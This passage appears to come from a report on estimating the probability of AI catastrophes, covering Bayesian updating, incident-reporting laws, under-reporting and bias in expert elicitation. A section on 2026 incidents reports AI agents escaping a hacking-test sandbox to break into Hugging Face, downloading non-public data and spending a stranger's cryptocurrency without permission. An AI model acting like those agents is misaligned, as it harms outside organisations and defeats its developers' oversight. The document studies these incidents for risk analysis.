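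After a quiet year, the two experts would still give almost the same probability for 2050. Most of the tight expert's drop from 62% to 60% comes from having one less year to go. The difference between the experts matters most after an event, which would make the first nearly certain of another but leave the second hardly more worried than before.

The survey also asked about timing, but the answer doesn't show whether the experts' prior was tight or loose, because it also depends on how they expected the rate to change. Assuming the event happens, they gave a 50% chance that it happens by 2035. If they meant an event by 2050 and assumed a constant rate, the tight prior implies 53% and the loose one 72%, so the tight prior fits their answer better. But if the use of AI grows by 8% a year and the danger grows with it, the loose prior also gives 50%.

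Disagreement among the panel's experts adds to the uncertainty of an analyst who relies on them. Suppose one expert is certain that the rate is 1 in 10 years and another is certain that it is 1 in 100 years. An analyst who trusts them equally starts with a mean rate of 1 in 18 years. Ten years without an event are 2.5 times as probable under the lower rate, so after such a decade the analyst's mean falls by about a third, to 1 in 28 years, even though neither expert has changed their estimate.

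A panel has to ask each expert for a spread as well as a probability. It can ask for three quantiles of the rate, as the NRC did for pipes, or ask how the expert's probability would change after certain news. If five years passed without an event, the loose prior would put the chance for the rest of the period at 44% and the tight one at 53%. If an event happened in the first year, the figures would be 92% and 67%, which are easier to tell apart. People may be poor at predicting how they will change their minds, so an analyst would do well to ask for both the quantiles and the reactions, and to discuss any mismatch with the expert.

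### What developers have to report

Updating on a year without incidents also requires knowing that none occurred. California's SB 53, a law on the most capable "frontier" AI models, has required developers to report "critical safety incidents" since 1 January 2026. According to the National Law Review, these include unauthorised access to a model's internal parameters or loss of control of a model, if either causes death or injury; any harm from a catastrophic risk; and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. An analysis for the California Assembly describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The financial threshold is a hundredth of the Institute's, so a frontier model that caused the event in the 62% forecast would almost certainly trigger a report.

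Developers have 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, the 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, so there is no 15-day deadline for incidents the developer hasn't discovered.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Commission's main enforcement powers began a year later. Its voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm, so a breach can count as a serious incident even if it injures no one.

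New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois followed in 2026 with Senate Bill 315, which KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes as the first law in the country to require outside safety auditors. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting California's SB 53 into practice, presents the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy. It also concludes that the state still needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

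As of late 2026, the public has seen none of the reports that developers may have filed in California. The statute exempts them from public records requests. The Office of Emergency Services may pass them to legislators and the governor, but those copies may omit what companies call trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). From 2027 the Office must publish an anonymised annual summary. The first is due on 1 January 2027, and the state's register of agency reports lists none so far (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*).

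An analyst could use a count from that summary as k in the gamma update, but would still lack a suitable exposure, such as the number of hours AI agents had run. The public can report incidents too, so the Office would also have to say whether two reports concerned the same event.

### The incidents of 2026

The public learned about the year's incidents mainly from companies, journalists and a lawsuit. In July, OpenAI agents taking an internal test of hacking ability left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it, and disclosed it on 16 July. The following week, OpenAI said its models were responsible (Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*). According to Mission Local, OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May.

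Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing in August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that nobody had been hurt and that the law excludes safety evaluations of this kind. The state's summary would therefore omit the most informative AI incident of the year so far. OpenAI has since asked California to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation (Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

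Over the following months, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations, and Meta also disclosed incidents. On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents of its own and announced a new internal process for reporting safety problems (Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). In October it disclosed four more and rated two of them "critical" (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

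All four happened in June, and OpenAI discovered three of them only in August or September. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, a Romanian news report, describes what the agents did. In one of the two critical cases, an agent altered an organisation's internal system and downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data. In the other, an agent took 24 years of data on hospital beds from a government site without permission. A third agent spent money from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet. These intrusions are serious, but they are far from 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage.

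The number of incidents depends on the source. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, and CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Attorney General Rob Bonta calling the break-in "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory had found the same problem. Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) quotes a Reuters report that OpenAI had earlier told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

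| Count | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 0 | Summaries of incident reports published by California |
| 3 | Outside organisations entered by Anthropic's models |
| 19 | Incidents on OpenAI's public page by mid-October |
| 80 | "Known incidents", according to Bonta |
| More than 100 | Organisations that OpenAI had notified |

These figures measure different things, since one incident can affect many organisations. Even the Hugging Face break-in is one event if the analyst counts attacks and about 700 if they count the agents that took part. Bonta's office told the Los Angeles Times that the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg", and that OpenAI had not answered detailed questions about them (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The office is suing OpenAI, so it has an interest in describing the attacks that way, but OpenAI's own late discoveries make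 the description plausible.

### How much silence counts when reports are missing

Suppose people report each event with probability r, whatever happens with the others. If events occur at rate λ, reports then arrive at rate rλ, and the probability of hearing nothing for t years is e^(−rλt). This is the probability of a silent record with full reporting over rt years. The posterior mean after k reports is therefore

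(a + k) / (b + rt).

If people report only a quarter of events, four years without a report provide as much evidence as one year known to have had no events. Under the loose prior, one year without a report would then lower the mean rate by 6%, instead of the 20% expected if every event were reported.

Reporting delays also make a period without reports weaker evidence that no incidents occurred. Nearly four months passed between OpenAI's June incidents and their publication. If delays follow an exponential distribution with a mean of four months, a year without reports is equivalent to slightly more than eight months without incidents, and the last three months of that year count as less than one. An analyst who updates every quarter and treats the latest three months without reports as three months without incidents will lower the estimate too quickly.

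If the Institute's event happened, nobody would overlook the 50 deaths, but people might not learn that AI had caused them. For instance, a hospital or power company may not know that a supplier's software relied on an AI system. Developers may also withhold reports.

In practice nobody knows r, so a lack of reports suggests that events are rare, but also that people are failing to report them. The next table starts from the loose prior, whose mean is 1 in 8 years.

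| Share of events that people report | Mean rate after 5 silent years | Mean rate after 20 silent years |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 in 18 years | 1 in 48 years |
| Half | 1 in 13 years | 1 in 28 years |
| Either 10% or 90%, equally likely at first | 1 in 12 years | 1 in 16 years |

The last two rows have the same average reporting rate. But after 20 years without a report, the analyst in the last row has raised the probability of poor reporting from 50% to 66%, so the lack of reports is now only weak evidence that incidents are rare.

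The effect is stronger if reporting might not work at all. Suppose there is a 10% chance that no event would ever become public and a 90% chance that every event would. The loose prior's mean falls to about a third of its starting value after 33 years without a report, then rises because continued silence makes it more probable that reporting doesn't work. For someone who relies only on California's published summaries, r = 0 until January 2027, so they can learn nothing from the absence of summaries before then.

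A gamma update cannot separate r from λ, because the number of reports depends only on their product. To separate them, the analyst needs a second source of reports. Ecologists estimate animal populations by catching and marking some animals, releasing them, and counting how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. Two lists of incidents can be compared in the same way. If developers found 30 incidents, victims found 20, and ten were on both lists, then developers found half of the incidents that victims found. That suggests about 60 incidents in total, of which 40 are known.

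This works only if the two lists are independent, and for AI they are not. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face break-in to its own models after Hugging Face had announced it. When one list leads investigators to items on the other, the overlap is too large and the estimated total too small. An audit of a random sample of agent records would give a better estimate of r. But OpenAI limited the outside investigators' access to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, so their report on the break-in shows little about how many incidents happened at other times.

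### Precursors and the chance that one becomes a catastrophe

Between the survey and mid-November, five months passed without an event of the Institute's kind. Updating on that fact alone would lower the loose prior's mean by 9%, during months when the public learned that AI agents had repeatedly broken into outside systems. To use those incidents, an analyst has to treat them as precursors:

rate of catastrophe = rate of precursors × probability that a precursor becomes a catastrophe.

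The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme for reactors in 1979, after the Lewis group's review. Plant operators have to report specified failures. NRC analysts place each failure in an event tree for that plant and calculate the probability that it would have led to core damage, given what had already gone wrong. They call an event a precursor if this probability is at least 1 in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

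In the path that Rasmussen's team calculated for a loss of grid power, a melt also required the backup feedwater system to fail (probability 0.00015) and nobody to restore power in time (0.2). A loss of grid power is therefore a precursor with a conditional probability of

0.00015 × 0.2 = 0.00003, or 1 in 33,000.

If the backup system is already out of action when the power fails, the probability is 0.2. Suppose 1,000 reactor-years bring 200 losses of power, one of them with the backup out of action, and no melt. Adding up the probabilities gives

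(199 × 0.00003 + 0.2) / 1,000 = 0.00021,

or about one melt in 4,900 reactor-years. The rule of three would rule out only rates above 1 in 333. The single worst precursor supplies 97% of the estimate, so the result depends heavily on whether the analysts judged that event correctly. It should also make them doubt the fault tree, which predicts only 0.03 such events in 200 losses of power.

There is no comparable event tree for AI. To score the Hugging Face break-in, an analyst would need the probability that agents that have broken into an outside system go on to kill 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. SaferAI's models split cyberattacks into steps, but they cover criminals using AI rather than agents acting without instructions.

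The number of incidents cannot replace an estimate of the probability that an incident becomes a major event. If Bonta's 80 incidents were independent and none became a major event, the rule of three puts that probability below about 3/80, or 3.75%. Multiplying by 80 incidents a year gives an upper bound of three major events a year. The rule of three gives the same bound for any single year without a major event, so the 80 incidents add no information. Precursor incidents help only when something besides the record, such as a model of the remaining steps, shows how close each one came to becoming a major event.

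The incidents are probably not independent either. Most of those on OpenAI's page happened in May or June, so they may share a few causes. If the 80 incidents amounted to only five independent trials, the upper bound on the conditional probability would be 45%.

### Why one report can move two experts in opposite directions

Suppose two experts agree that a certain precursor happens once in ten years on average and that one in ten precursors becomes a catastrophe, so both expect one catastrophe in 100 years. Expert A is unsure how often the precursor happens but confident about how often it becomes a catastrophe. The reverse is true of Expert B. Each expert states a gamma prior for the precursor's rate and a beta prior for the proportion of precursors that become catastrophes.

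| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of precursors | 1 in 10 years, held as firmly as after 10 years of data | The same, held as firmly as after 100 years of data |
| Chance that one becomes a catastrophe | 10%, held as firmly as after 100 precursors | 10%, held as firmly as after one precursor |
| Catastrophe rate at the start | 1 in 100 years | 1 in 100 years |
| After a year with one harmless precursor | 1 in 56 years | 1 in 184 years |

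For expert A, the report nearly doubles the precursor's rate, from 1/10 to 2/11, and hardly changes the conditional probability. The catastrophe rate becomes

(2/11) × (10/101) = 0.018.

Expert B's precursor rate hardly changes, but a precursor that did no harm halves the conditional probability, from 0.1/1 to 0.1/2:

(11/101) × (0.1/2) = 0.0054.

Both experts applied Bayes' rule correctly. NASA officials reasoned like expert B when they treated the Shuttle's flights with eroded O-rings as evidence of safety, although the designers had not intended the rings to erode at all.

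Experts also disagreed about the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI called it a "warning shot". Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to calling it a loss of human control, because the agents were doing a task people had given them, with a faulty measure of success. On her account, better-designed tests might prevent a repeat, and the incident would be weaker evidence about AI systems that act against their developers' wishes.

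An expert's present mean estimate of the rate must equal the probability-weighted average of the mean estimates the expert would give after each outcome they consider possible, including a catastrophe. An expert who would raise the estimate both after an incident and after a year without one has therefore made a mistake.

### Whether quiet years can separate rival theories

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* (2026), an online essay, argues that no amount of uneventful experience will reconcile opposing views of AI catastrophe. It calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks give nearly the same value for it on the available evidence. The chance of an extinction-level asteroid impact is canonical because observations of orbits bear directly on it. For AI, the essay argues, a theory that predicts doom and a theory that predicts safety both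 fit the history so far. The likelihood ratio between them therefore stays close to 1, and the posterior odds stay close to the prior odds.

Experts who average over many theories can still disagree widely. Suppose high-risk theories give a 60% chance of catastrophe and low-risk theories give 1%. Someone who favours the first group by 99 to 1 gets a total of 59%, while someone who favours the second group by as much gets under 2%. The essay traces such differences to the concepts people start from. In the idealised reasoning it uses, each extra bit needed to state a theory halves its prior probability, so a theory that takes ten more bits to state in one person's language than in another's gets a prior about 1,000 times lower from the first person. Real experts do not calculate their priors this way, as the essay accepts, but the sceptics and concerned specialists of 2023 were also far apart,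 at 0.12% and 20%.

The essay's claim that even a thousand years of safe AI would not overcome the priors is too strong as stated. Suppose one theory puts the rate of catastrophe at 3% a year and another puts it at 0.1%. Over t years without a catastrophe, the odds in favour of the lower-rate theory grow by a factor of e^(0.029t). Ten years multiply the odds by only 1.3, and even odds take about 103 years to reach 20 to 1. But after a thousand years, the odds would be trillions to one.

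The essay's conclusion does follow if the worried experts' theory predicts no danger until AI gains some ability it does not yet have. Quiet years before then are equally likely under both theories, so no number of them favors either one. This is an assumption about the theories, not something the essay proves about unprecedented events. An elicitor can check whether it holds by asking worried experts which ability they have in mind and when they expect AI to gain it. If AI gains that ability and nothing happens, the quiet years that follow are evidence against their theory. If an expert then names a more advanced ability, the elicitor will still have a record that the first prediction failed.

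The essay also argues that new evidence can widen disagreement. If an AI system finds many unknown software flaws, one person may conclude that its abilities are growing faster than people's ability to control it, while another may expect the news to prompt regulation that makes later systems safer. The essay's model predicts permanent disagreement when more than half of the evidence widens the gap. That share is an assumption too, and nobody has measured it for real experts.

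No finite observation can confirm a "permanent loss of humanity's potential", because humanity might always recover later. Any rule that classifies the outcome after a limited time will therefore misclassify some futures. This is a good reason not to elicit probabilities for events defined that way, but it does not affect the 62% forecast, which has a deadline and a threshold in deaths and dollars.

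The essay proposes that the rival sides agree in advance on a precursor and on which way it would move their estimates. Suppose the high-risk theory predicts a certain kind of incident every two years and the low-risk theory predicts one every 20 years. Four years without an incident would favour the low-risk theory by 6 to 1, and one incident in the first year would favour the high-risk theory by about as much. With the catastrophe rates above, it would take about 62 years without a catastrophe to favour the low-risk theory by 6 to 1.

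Such a test also needs reliable reports of the chosen precursor. OpenAI's proposed amendment to SB 53 would cover conduct that could bypass an outside party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That definition would be usable if sceptics and worried experts both predicted the number of incidents before seeing the counts.

### Conservative inference from part of a prior

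An expert who won't state a whole prior distribution may still be willing to describe part of it. Conservative Bayesian inference, developed by software reliability researchers at City, University of London, uses only that partial description. The analyst considers every prior consistent with it, updates each on the incident record, and reports the worst result.

The 62% forecast is itself a partial statement. If nothing happens for s years, the probability of reaching 2050 without an event becomes

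0.38 / P(s quiet years).

The worst case is therefore the prior that made the quiet years most probable, held by an expert who is certain that the rate is one event in 25 years and so learns nothing about it from the record. After five quiet years, this expert's probability of an event by 2050 falls from 62% to 54%, only because less time remains. At the other extreme, five quiet years would lower the probability to almost zero for an expert who thought the rate was either zero or so high that an event would come almost at once. The forecast alone is therefore consistent with any figure from 0% to 54%, and a cautious regulator would have to use 54%.

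A statement about the rate itself can be more useful. Suppose an expert says only that they are 90% sure the rate is below 1 in 100 years. The most pessimistic prior consistent with this puts 90% of the probability at 1 in 100 and the remaining 10% at a single higher rate, high enough to raise the mean but low enough to remain plausible after the years without an event.

| Quiet years | Worst-case mean rate |
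|---|---|
| 0 | No limit |
| 1 | 1 in 20 years |
| 5 | 1 in 56 years |
| 10 | 1 in 72 years |
| 100 | 1 in 96 years |

The first few years without an incident lower the estimate sharply because they make very high rates unlikely. After that, the estimate approaches 1 in 100 but never falls below it, because the expert assigned no probability to lower rates. An expert who thinks the rate could be lower has to add another judgment, such as being 50% sure that it is below 1 in 1,000.

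The adjustment for under-reporting is the same as before. If people report only a quarter of events, ten years without a report count as only 2.5, and the worst-case mean is 1 in 39 instead of 1 in 72. If the reported fraction r is unknown, a conservative analyst uses the lowest value that the evidence allows.

The method avoids having to choose between a shape of 0.5 and a shape of 5, but nobody believes a prior that puts all its probability on two values. The worst-case prior also changes with the record, placing the remaining 10% of the probability at about one event a year after one quiet year and at one event in nine years after ten. The result is therefore an upper limit on the mean, and a regulator weighing costs against benefits may want an estimate instead. The limit also depends on how accurate the expert's 90% confidence is. If experts who say they are 90% sure are right only 70%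 of the time, as in the pipe-break panel's training exercise, the worst-case mean after ten quiet years rises from 1 in 72 to about 1 in 42.

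## How interested parties can bias an elicited prior

These updates all treat the prior as an expert's honest opinion, but a developer seeking to release an AI system gains from a low estimate of its danger, and a campaigner trying to stop the release gains from a high one. A regulator may need a figure that supports a rule it has already drafted, and a researcher may win more funding if the danger looks serious. *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis* (2015) distinguishes between biases caused by faulty reasoning and biases caused by preferring a particular result. People can have the second kind without lying. According to the University of Cambridge's *Experts Only*, two researchers warned in *Nature* that experts' judgments depend partly on whether they stand to gain or lose, and that experts often greatly overestimate their own objectivity.

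### Choices made before the experts answer

Whoever defines the event can change the estimate without influencing any expert. The pipe-break panel's figures leave out earthquakes, for example, so a plant owner who quoted them as the total rate would mislead people. A developer could ask experts only about harm from AI systems "in normal use", which would leave out the Hugging Face break-in because it happened during a test. An elicitor can guard against this by asking for the rate with and without each disputed exclusion, but this makes the session longer, and tired experts may start repeating themselves.

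The choice of panel matters most when specialists disagree about more than the data. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, a study of two flame retardants, concluded that the combination and type of experts had "most certainly" affected the outcome. *Quantifying the Effects of Expert Selection and Elicitation Design on Experts’ Confidence* (2016) provides numerical evidence of such effects in cost estimates for future energy technologies. Organisers can let opposing sides nominate equal numbers of experts, but this gives a small minority half the seats. They can also exclude anyone with a stake, but people who know a developer's systems well often work or have worked there.

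A developer that supplies the briefing material can select its most favourable tests. SHELF lets the experts add missing evidence, but they can't add tests that only the developer has seen. A critic with access to the same records could write a second briefing, though the developer would have to disclose some confidential information and the experts would have more to read. The material can also distort a classical-model study if it contains the answer to a seed question, because experts who noticed the answer would receive more weight in the combined estimate. Hanea and Nane warn that this would invalidate the test.

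The organisers can also change the weights through their choice of seeds. In the earlier example of the classical model, three experts answered ten questions whose true answers ran from 22 to 78. Suppose an organiser drops the lowest and highest, calling them unrepresentative. Expert C gets no weight either way, but the other two change places:

| Seeds used | A's weight | B's weight | Chance that the machine's failure rate exceeds 1 in 1,000 |
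|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 80% | 20% | 14% |
| Without 22 and 78 | 31% | 69% | 36% |

The experts' answers are the same in both rows. Real panels are also sensitive to the choice of seeds. In the 2021 interview *Building on Foundations*, Roger Cooke says that removing a single seed from a typical study can change an expert's calibration score by a factor of two or three.

Organisers should fix the seed questions before any answers arrive and publish them afterwards, which some older studies did not do. Hanea and Nane also advise analysts to write the questions with the help of one or two specialists in the field. Those specialists then can't join the panel, which is a loss in a small field.

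### Proper scoring rules and the question nobody scores

A scoring rule pays or penalises forecasters according to the probability they stated and what then happened. It is proper if forecasters who state what they really believe can expect at least as good a score as with any other answer. It is strictly proper if every other answer has a worse expected score. In Boutilier, in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, the condition is

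S(p, p) ≥ S(r, p) for every r,

where p is the forecaster's belief, r is a possible report, and S(r, p) is the score that someone who believes p expects from reporting r.

Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 10% chance. If the penalty is the distance between the stated probability r and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), the expected penalty is

0.1(1 − r) + 0.9r = 0.1 + 0.8r.

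This is lowest at r = 0, so the forecaster does best by calling the event impossible. If the penalty is the square of that distance, the expected penalty is

0.1(1 − r)² + 0.9r² = 0.09 + (r − 0.1)².

This is lowest at r = 0.1, the forecaster's real belief, so the squared penalty is strictly proper.

For rare events, a strictly proper scoring rule may provide almost no incentive to be honest. An expert who believes the probability is 1 in 1,000 but says 1 in a million raises the expected squared penalty by about one millionth. Even if each unit of penalty cost $1 million, the lie would cost the expert only about $1 on average. A logarithmic penalty, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, would raise this to about $5,900. But if the event occurred, the expert would owe nearly $14 million, which few could pay.

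An expert can easily have a large stake in the decision. Suppose a regulator will allow a release if the expert puts the annual risk below 1 in 10,000, and the expert owns shares that would gain $100,000 if the release went ahead. Boutilier proposes paying experts for what they give up by answering honestly. In general, this guarantees honesty only if the decision-maker fully knows the expert's interests. With partial knowledge, Boutilier can only bound how much an expert might gain by lying and how much harm the lie might do. The remedy could also mean paying the most to the experts with the largest conflicts of interest, which a public body would find hard to defend.

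The classical model rewards experts with influence instead of money. Its weights are strictly proper only "asymptotically", as Hanea and Nane put it, because the argument for honesty assumes an unlimited number of seed questions. With ten, an expert can score higher by answering dishonestly. Suppose all ten true answers fall inside an expert's ranges, five above the expert's medians and five below. The calibration score is 0.55. If the expert had deliberately set one range too high and another too low to contain the true answer, the score would have been 0.83.

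Cooke accepts in the interview that experts could game the system, but says this would be "easy to spot". He is probably right about a range that no informed person could believe. An expert who answers every seed honestly and then gives a biased answer to the target question is much harder to spot, because the calibration score uses only the seeds. In the example with all ten seeds, A gave a 5% chance that the machine's failure rate exceeded 1 in 1,000. If A privately thought the chance was 50%, as B did, an honest answer would have made the combined figure 50% instead of 14%. The false answer would have this much influence because A did well on the seeds.

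A variant of the model can even give such an expert more weight for false precision. It weights each expert separately on each question, based on their calibration on the seed questions and their information score on the question itself. Suppose two experts are equally well calibrated and both have an information score of 1.15 on the target question. If one of them narrows their range until their score is 1.76, their weight on that question rises from 50% to 60%. Because the true answer is never learned, they aren't penalised if the narrower range is wrong.

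Some analysts mix the seed and target questions in random order. Experts may recognise seeds about the past, but seeds about the near future are harder to pick out, and an expert who doesn't know which answers will be scored has a reason to be honest throughout. Using seeds about the near future means the analyst has to wait for the results. Mixing also can't disguise a question about a catastrophe, since every expert knows it may never be resolved.

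### One expert's power under each pooling rule

Suppose eleven experts put the annual rate of a catastrophe at one in a million and a twelfth puts it at one in a thousand. The arithmetic mean is

(11 × 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻³) / 12 = 8.4 × 10⁻⁵,

which is 84 times what the other eleven believe. The geometric mean is

(10⁻⁶)^(11/12) × (10⁻³)^(1/12) = 1.8 × 10⁻⁶,

which is only 1.8 times as high. If the twelfth expert instead goes a thousandfold lower than the others, to one in a billion, the geometric mean falls by the same factor of 1.8, but the arithmetic mean falls by only a twelfth.

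| Pooling rule | Twelfth expert says 1 in 1,000 | Twelfth expert says 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 in 11,900 | 1 in 1.09 million |
| Geometric mean | 1 in 562,000 | 1 in 1.78 million |
| Median | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

A campaigner on the panel would therefore prefer the arithmetic mean, and could raise it to 8.3% by claiming that the catastrophe was certain. A developer's employee would prefer the geometric mean, and could reduce it to zero by calling the catastrophe impossible. An organiser who chooses the rule after seeing the answers can also bias the result. Committing to a rule in advance, as in the classical model, prevents the organiser from doing this, but the rule may then suit the actual answers badly.

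In the Livermore earthquake study of the 1980s, several experts supplied models of how shaking weakens with distance. Livermore recognised in 1987 that the fifth expert's model could dominate the highest estimates (US Department of Energy (DOE), *Seismic Working Group Meeting of March 11 1991* (1992)). DOE later used the study to write guidelines for its own sites. In a comment in DOE (1992), a reviewer says that including this expert would raise the peak acceleration used in the guidelines by 25–40%, and argues for leaving him out.

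DOE's *Seismic Hazard Position* (1992) left the expert out. He had by then changed his model, and preliminary new results for the Savannah River site were closer to the old results without him than to those with him. This supports the decision, though other experts had revised their answers too. Nobody accused him of exaggerating. If anyone had a financial interest, it was the department, which would have had to design its own facilities for stronger shaking if it had kept him in. Because one expert can raise an average, organisers have a reason to remove an expert who may be right.

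Experts may also exaggerate to cancel out one another's influence. *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi, 2024) models experts who all want the best outcome for society but disagree about probabilities, so each wants the pooled probability to match their own belief. Suppose two experts believe that an event has a 20% and a 40% chance, and the group uses the arithmetic mean, which would be 30% if both were honest. The first lowers their answer to pull the mean down, and the second raises theirs to pull it up. The first can go no lower than 0%, so the second can say 80% and get a mean of 40%. Their answers are then 80 percentage points apart, and a reader would think they disagree far more than they do.

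For n experts, Chambers and colleagues show that the result is the median of their true beliefs and the fractions 1/n, 2/n, up to (n − 1)/n. With the same figures, the panel of twelve would put the probability of a catastrophe in a given year at 1 in 1,000, because eleven experts would answer zero and the twelfth would answer 1.2%, twelve times their real belief. For small probabilities, then, the most worried expert determines the result. The model assumes that the experts know one another's beliefs, which is more plausible after a group discussion than before it, and it does not show that real experts behave this way.

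Laraki and Varloot (2021), in *Level-Strategypoof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty*, look for aggregation rules that remove experts' incentive to exaggerate when nobody can pay them by results because the event is far off or potentially catastrophic. One of their rules takes the median, for each possible level of damage, of the experts' probabilities that the damage will be no worse. An expert can't move that median closer to their own belief by exaggerating.

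Under this rule, however, the twelfth expert's warning has no effect. Laraki and Varloot offer another rule that gives minorities more influence. With twelve experts and a single event, it combines their answers with thirteen fixed values (0, 1/12, 2/12 and so on up to 1) and takes the median. The median of these 25 numbers is 1 in 1,000, the twelfth expert's figure. Both rules resist exaggeration, but their results differ by a factor of 1,000, so whoever chooses between them can still greatly influence the prior.

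### A confident low prior and missing reports

Suppose a certain kind of serious incident happened four times last year, but a developer's expert had put the rate at one in ten years. In gamma terms, the expert could hold that estimate loosely, as 0.1 incidents in one year, or firmly, as 10 incidents in 100 years. The developer could disclose all four incidents or only one. An analyst who takes the record at face value gets these rates:

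| Prior | Four incidents disclosed | One incident disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Held loosely | 2.05 a year | 0.55 a year |
| Held firmly | 0.14 a year | 0.11 a year |

Withholding reports hides the evidence that the firm prior was wrong, even though full disclosure would barely raise the estimate. Under the firm prior, the chance of four or more incidents in a year was about 1 in 160,000, so any analyst who saw four reports and checked would reject the prior. The chance of at least one was about 1 in 11, so a single report would not look suspicious.

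A low prior also makes missing reports look normal. Someone who expects one incident every ten years would see a 90% chance of none in a given year, so a year without reports gives them no reason to ask questions. If they expected four a year, the chance of none would be only 2%, and they would want to know whether the developer was looking for incidents.

OpenAI discovered three of its four June incidents only in August or September. This is evidence of poor detection rather than deliberate withholding, but an analyst who updated in July would have made the same error either way. Auditors could check a random sample of a developer's records, though this would give outsiders access to confidential data. A regulator could also limit the amount of exposure a prior represents to what the expert can justify from comparable systems. This would prevent an expert from claiming a century of imaginary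 experience, but it would also discard real knowledge that can't be expressed as exposure.

### Risk grades in words

A developer can avoid stating a prior by grading a risk as "low". One reader may take this to mean 1 in 100 a year and another 1 in a million, a 10,000-fold difference. If the event then happens, the developer can say that it meant the higher figure. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* lists the inadequacy of relying only on such language as one of the main issues in elicitation.

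Suppose a developer grades 20 independent risks as low and four of the events happen within a year. If it had graded each one "below 5% within a year", its forecasts would have implied at most a 1.6% chance of four or more events, and they would look poor. Because it said only "low", nobody can score them. Regulators could require a probability range, an exact event and a deadline with every grade. Developers may object that numbers would make their estimates look more precise than they are, but they can give a wide range. The range should come from the people who judged the risk, not from a standard table like the one NASA used to turn "remote" into 1 in 100,000.

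### Demonstrated and possible manipulation

Direct evidence that experts slant their answers is scarce. Planning agencies in Russia and Japan have used Delphi studies to ask scientists which research matters most. *Self Interest and Scientists* (AAAS, 2016), a conference abstract, reports that in some circumstances the scientists' answers changed over time in ways that consistently favoured their own interests. However, the scientists were ranking research rather than estimating a danger, and it is unclear from the pattern whether they favoured their interests knowingly.

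Cooke recalls only one case in which he and his colleagues suspected that an expert's business interests had influenced the answers. This suggests that crude manipulation is rare, but it counts only cases that someone noticed. Laraki and Varloot point to controversies over conflicts of interest on advisory committees to the US Food and Drug Administration, which follows the committees' recommendations about 70% of the time. Such conflicts give experts a motive to bias their answers but don't prove that they did.

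SSHAC blamed procedures for the disagreement between the two earthquake studies, though the sponsors' interests could also explain it. Livermore worked for the regulator, and the Electric Power Research Institute worked for the utilities. DOE thought that Livermore's mean might be much too high, which would have suited a cautious regulator, and that the utilities' study might understate its uncertainty, which would have suited an industry concerned about costs. But the two studies' medians were much closer together than their means, which is hard to explain if either sponsor had pushed its whole panel in one direction.

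None of these cases shows an expert stating a probability they did not believe. The effects of choosing the panel, seed questions and pooling rule are better documented because an analyst can often change one of these choices and recalculate the result. These choices can bias the result even without bad faith, so an honest organiser has to guard against them too.

### Safeguards and their limits

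An independent facilitator can stop a sponsor from steering the discussion. Bojke, Soares and colleagues, in *Developing a reference protocol for expert elicitation in healthcare decision making*, define a facilitator as "unbiased, impartial", but a person in that role may still be biased, especially if the developer is paying. A National Academies panel that reviewed SSHAC's report faced a similar problem, because helping to produce the report could have compromised its review. The panel agreed with the NRC to keep its dealings with SSHAC at arm's length. This kind of independence takes time and money, and a facilitator from outside the field may not notice when an expert's argument is weak.

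Disclosure is easier to arrange. Hanea and Nane suggest that experts declare conflicts of interest when they agree to take part. Bojke and colleagues' report lists two authors' private consulting work. Disclosure lets an analyst compare the answers of experts who have a stake with those of experts who don't, though it does not make the answers honest. For AI, experts should disclose campaigning work and research grants as well as shares and salaries.

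Organisers can also publish each expert's answers, so that readers can try another pooling rule. Cooke gives Rasmussen's reactor study credit for doing this, because its raw data showed very large differences between the experts. Naming the experts would let readers compare their answers with their interests, but it could also make employees less willing to contradict their employers. As a compromise, organisers can list each expert's type of employer instead of their name, though on a panel of twelve this may be enough to identify someone.

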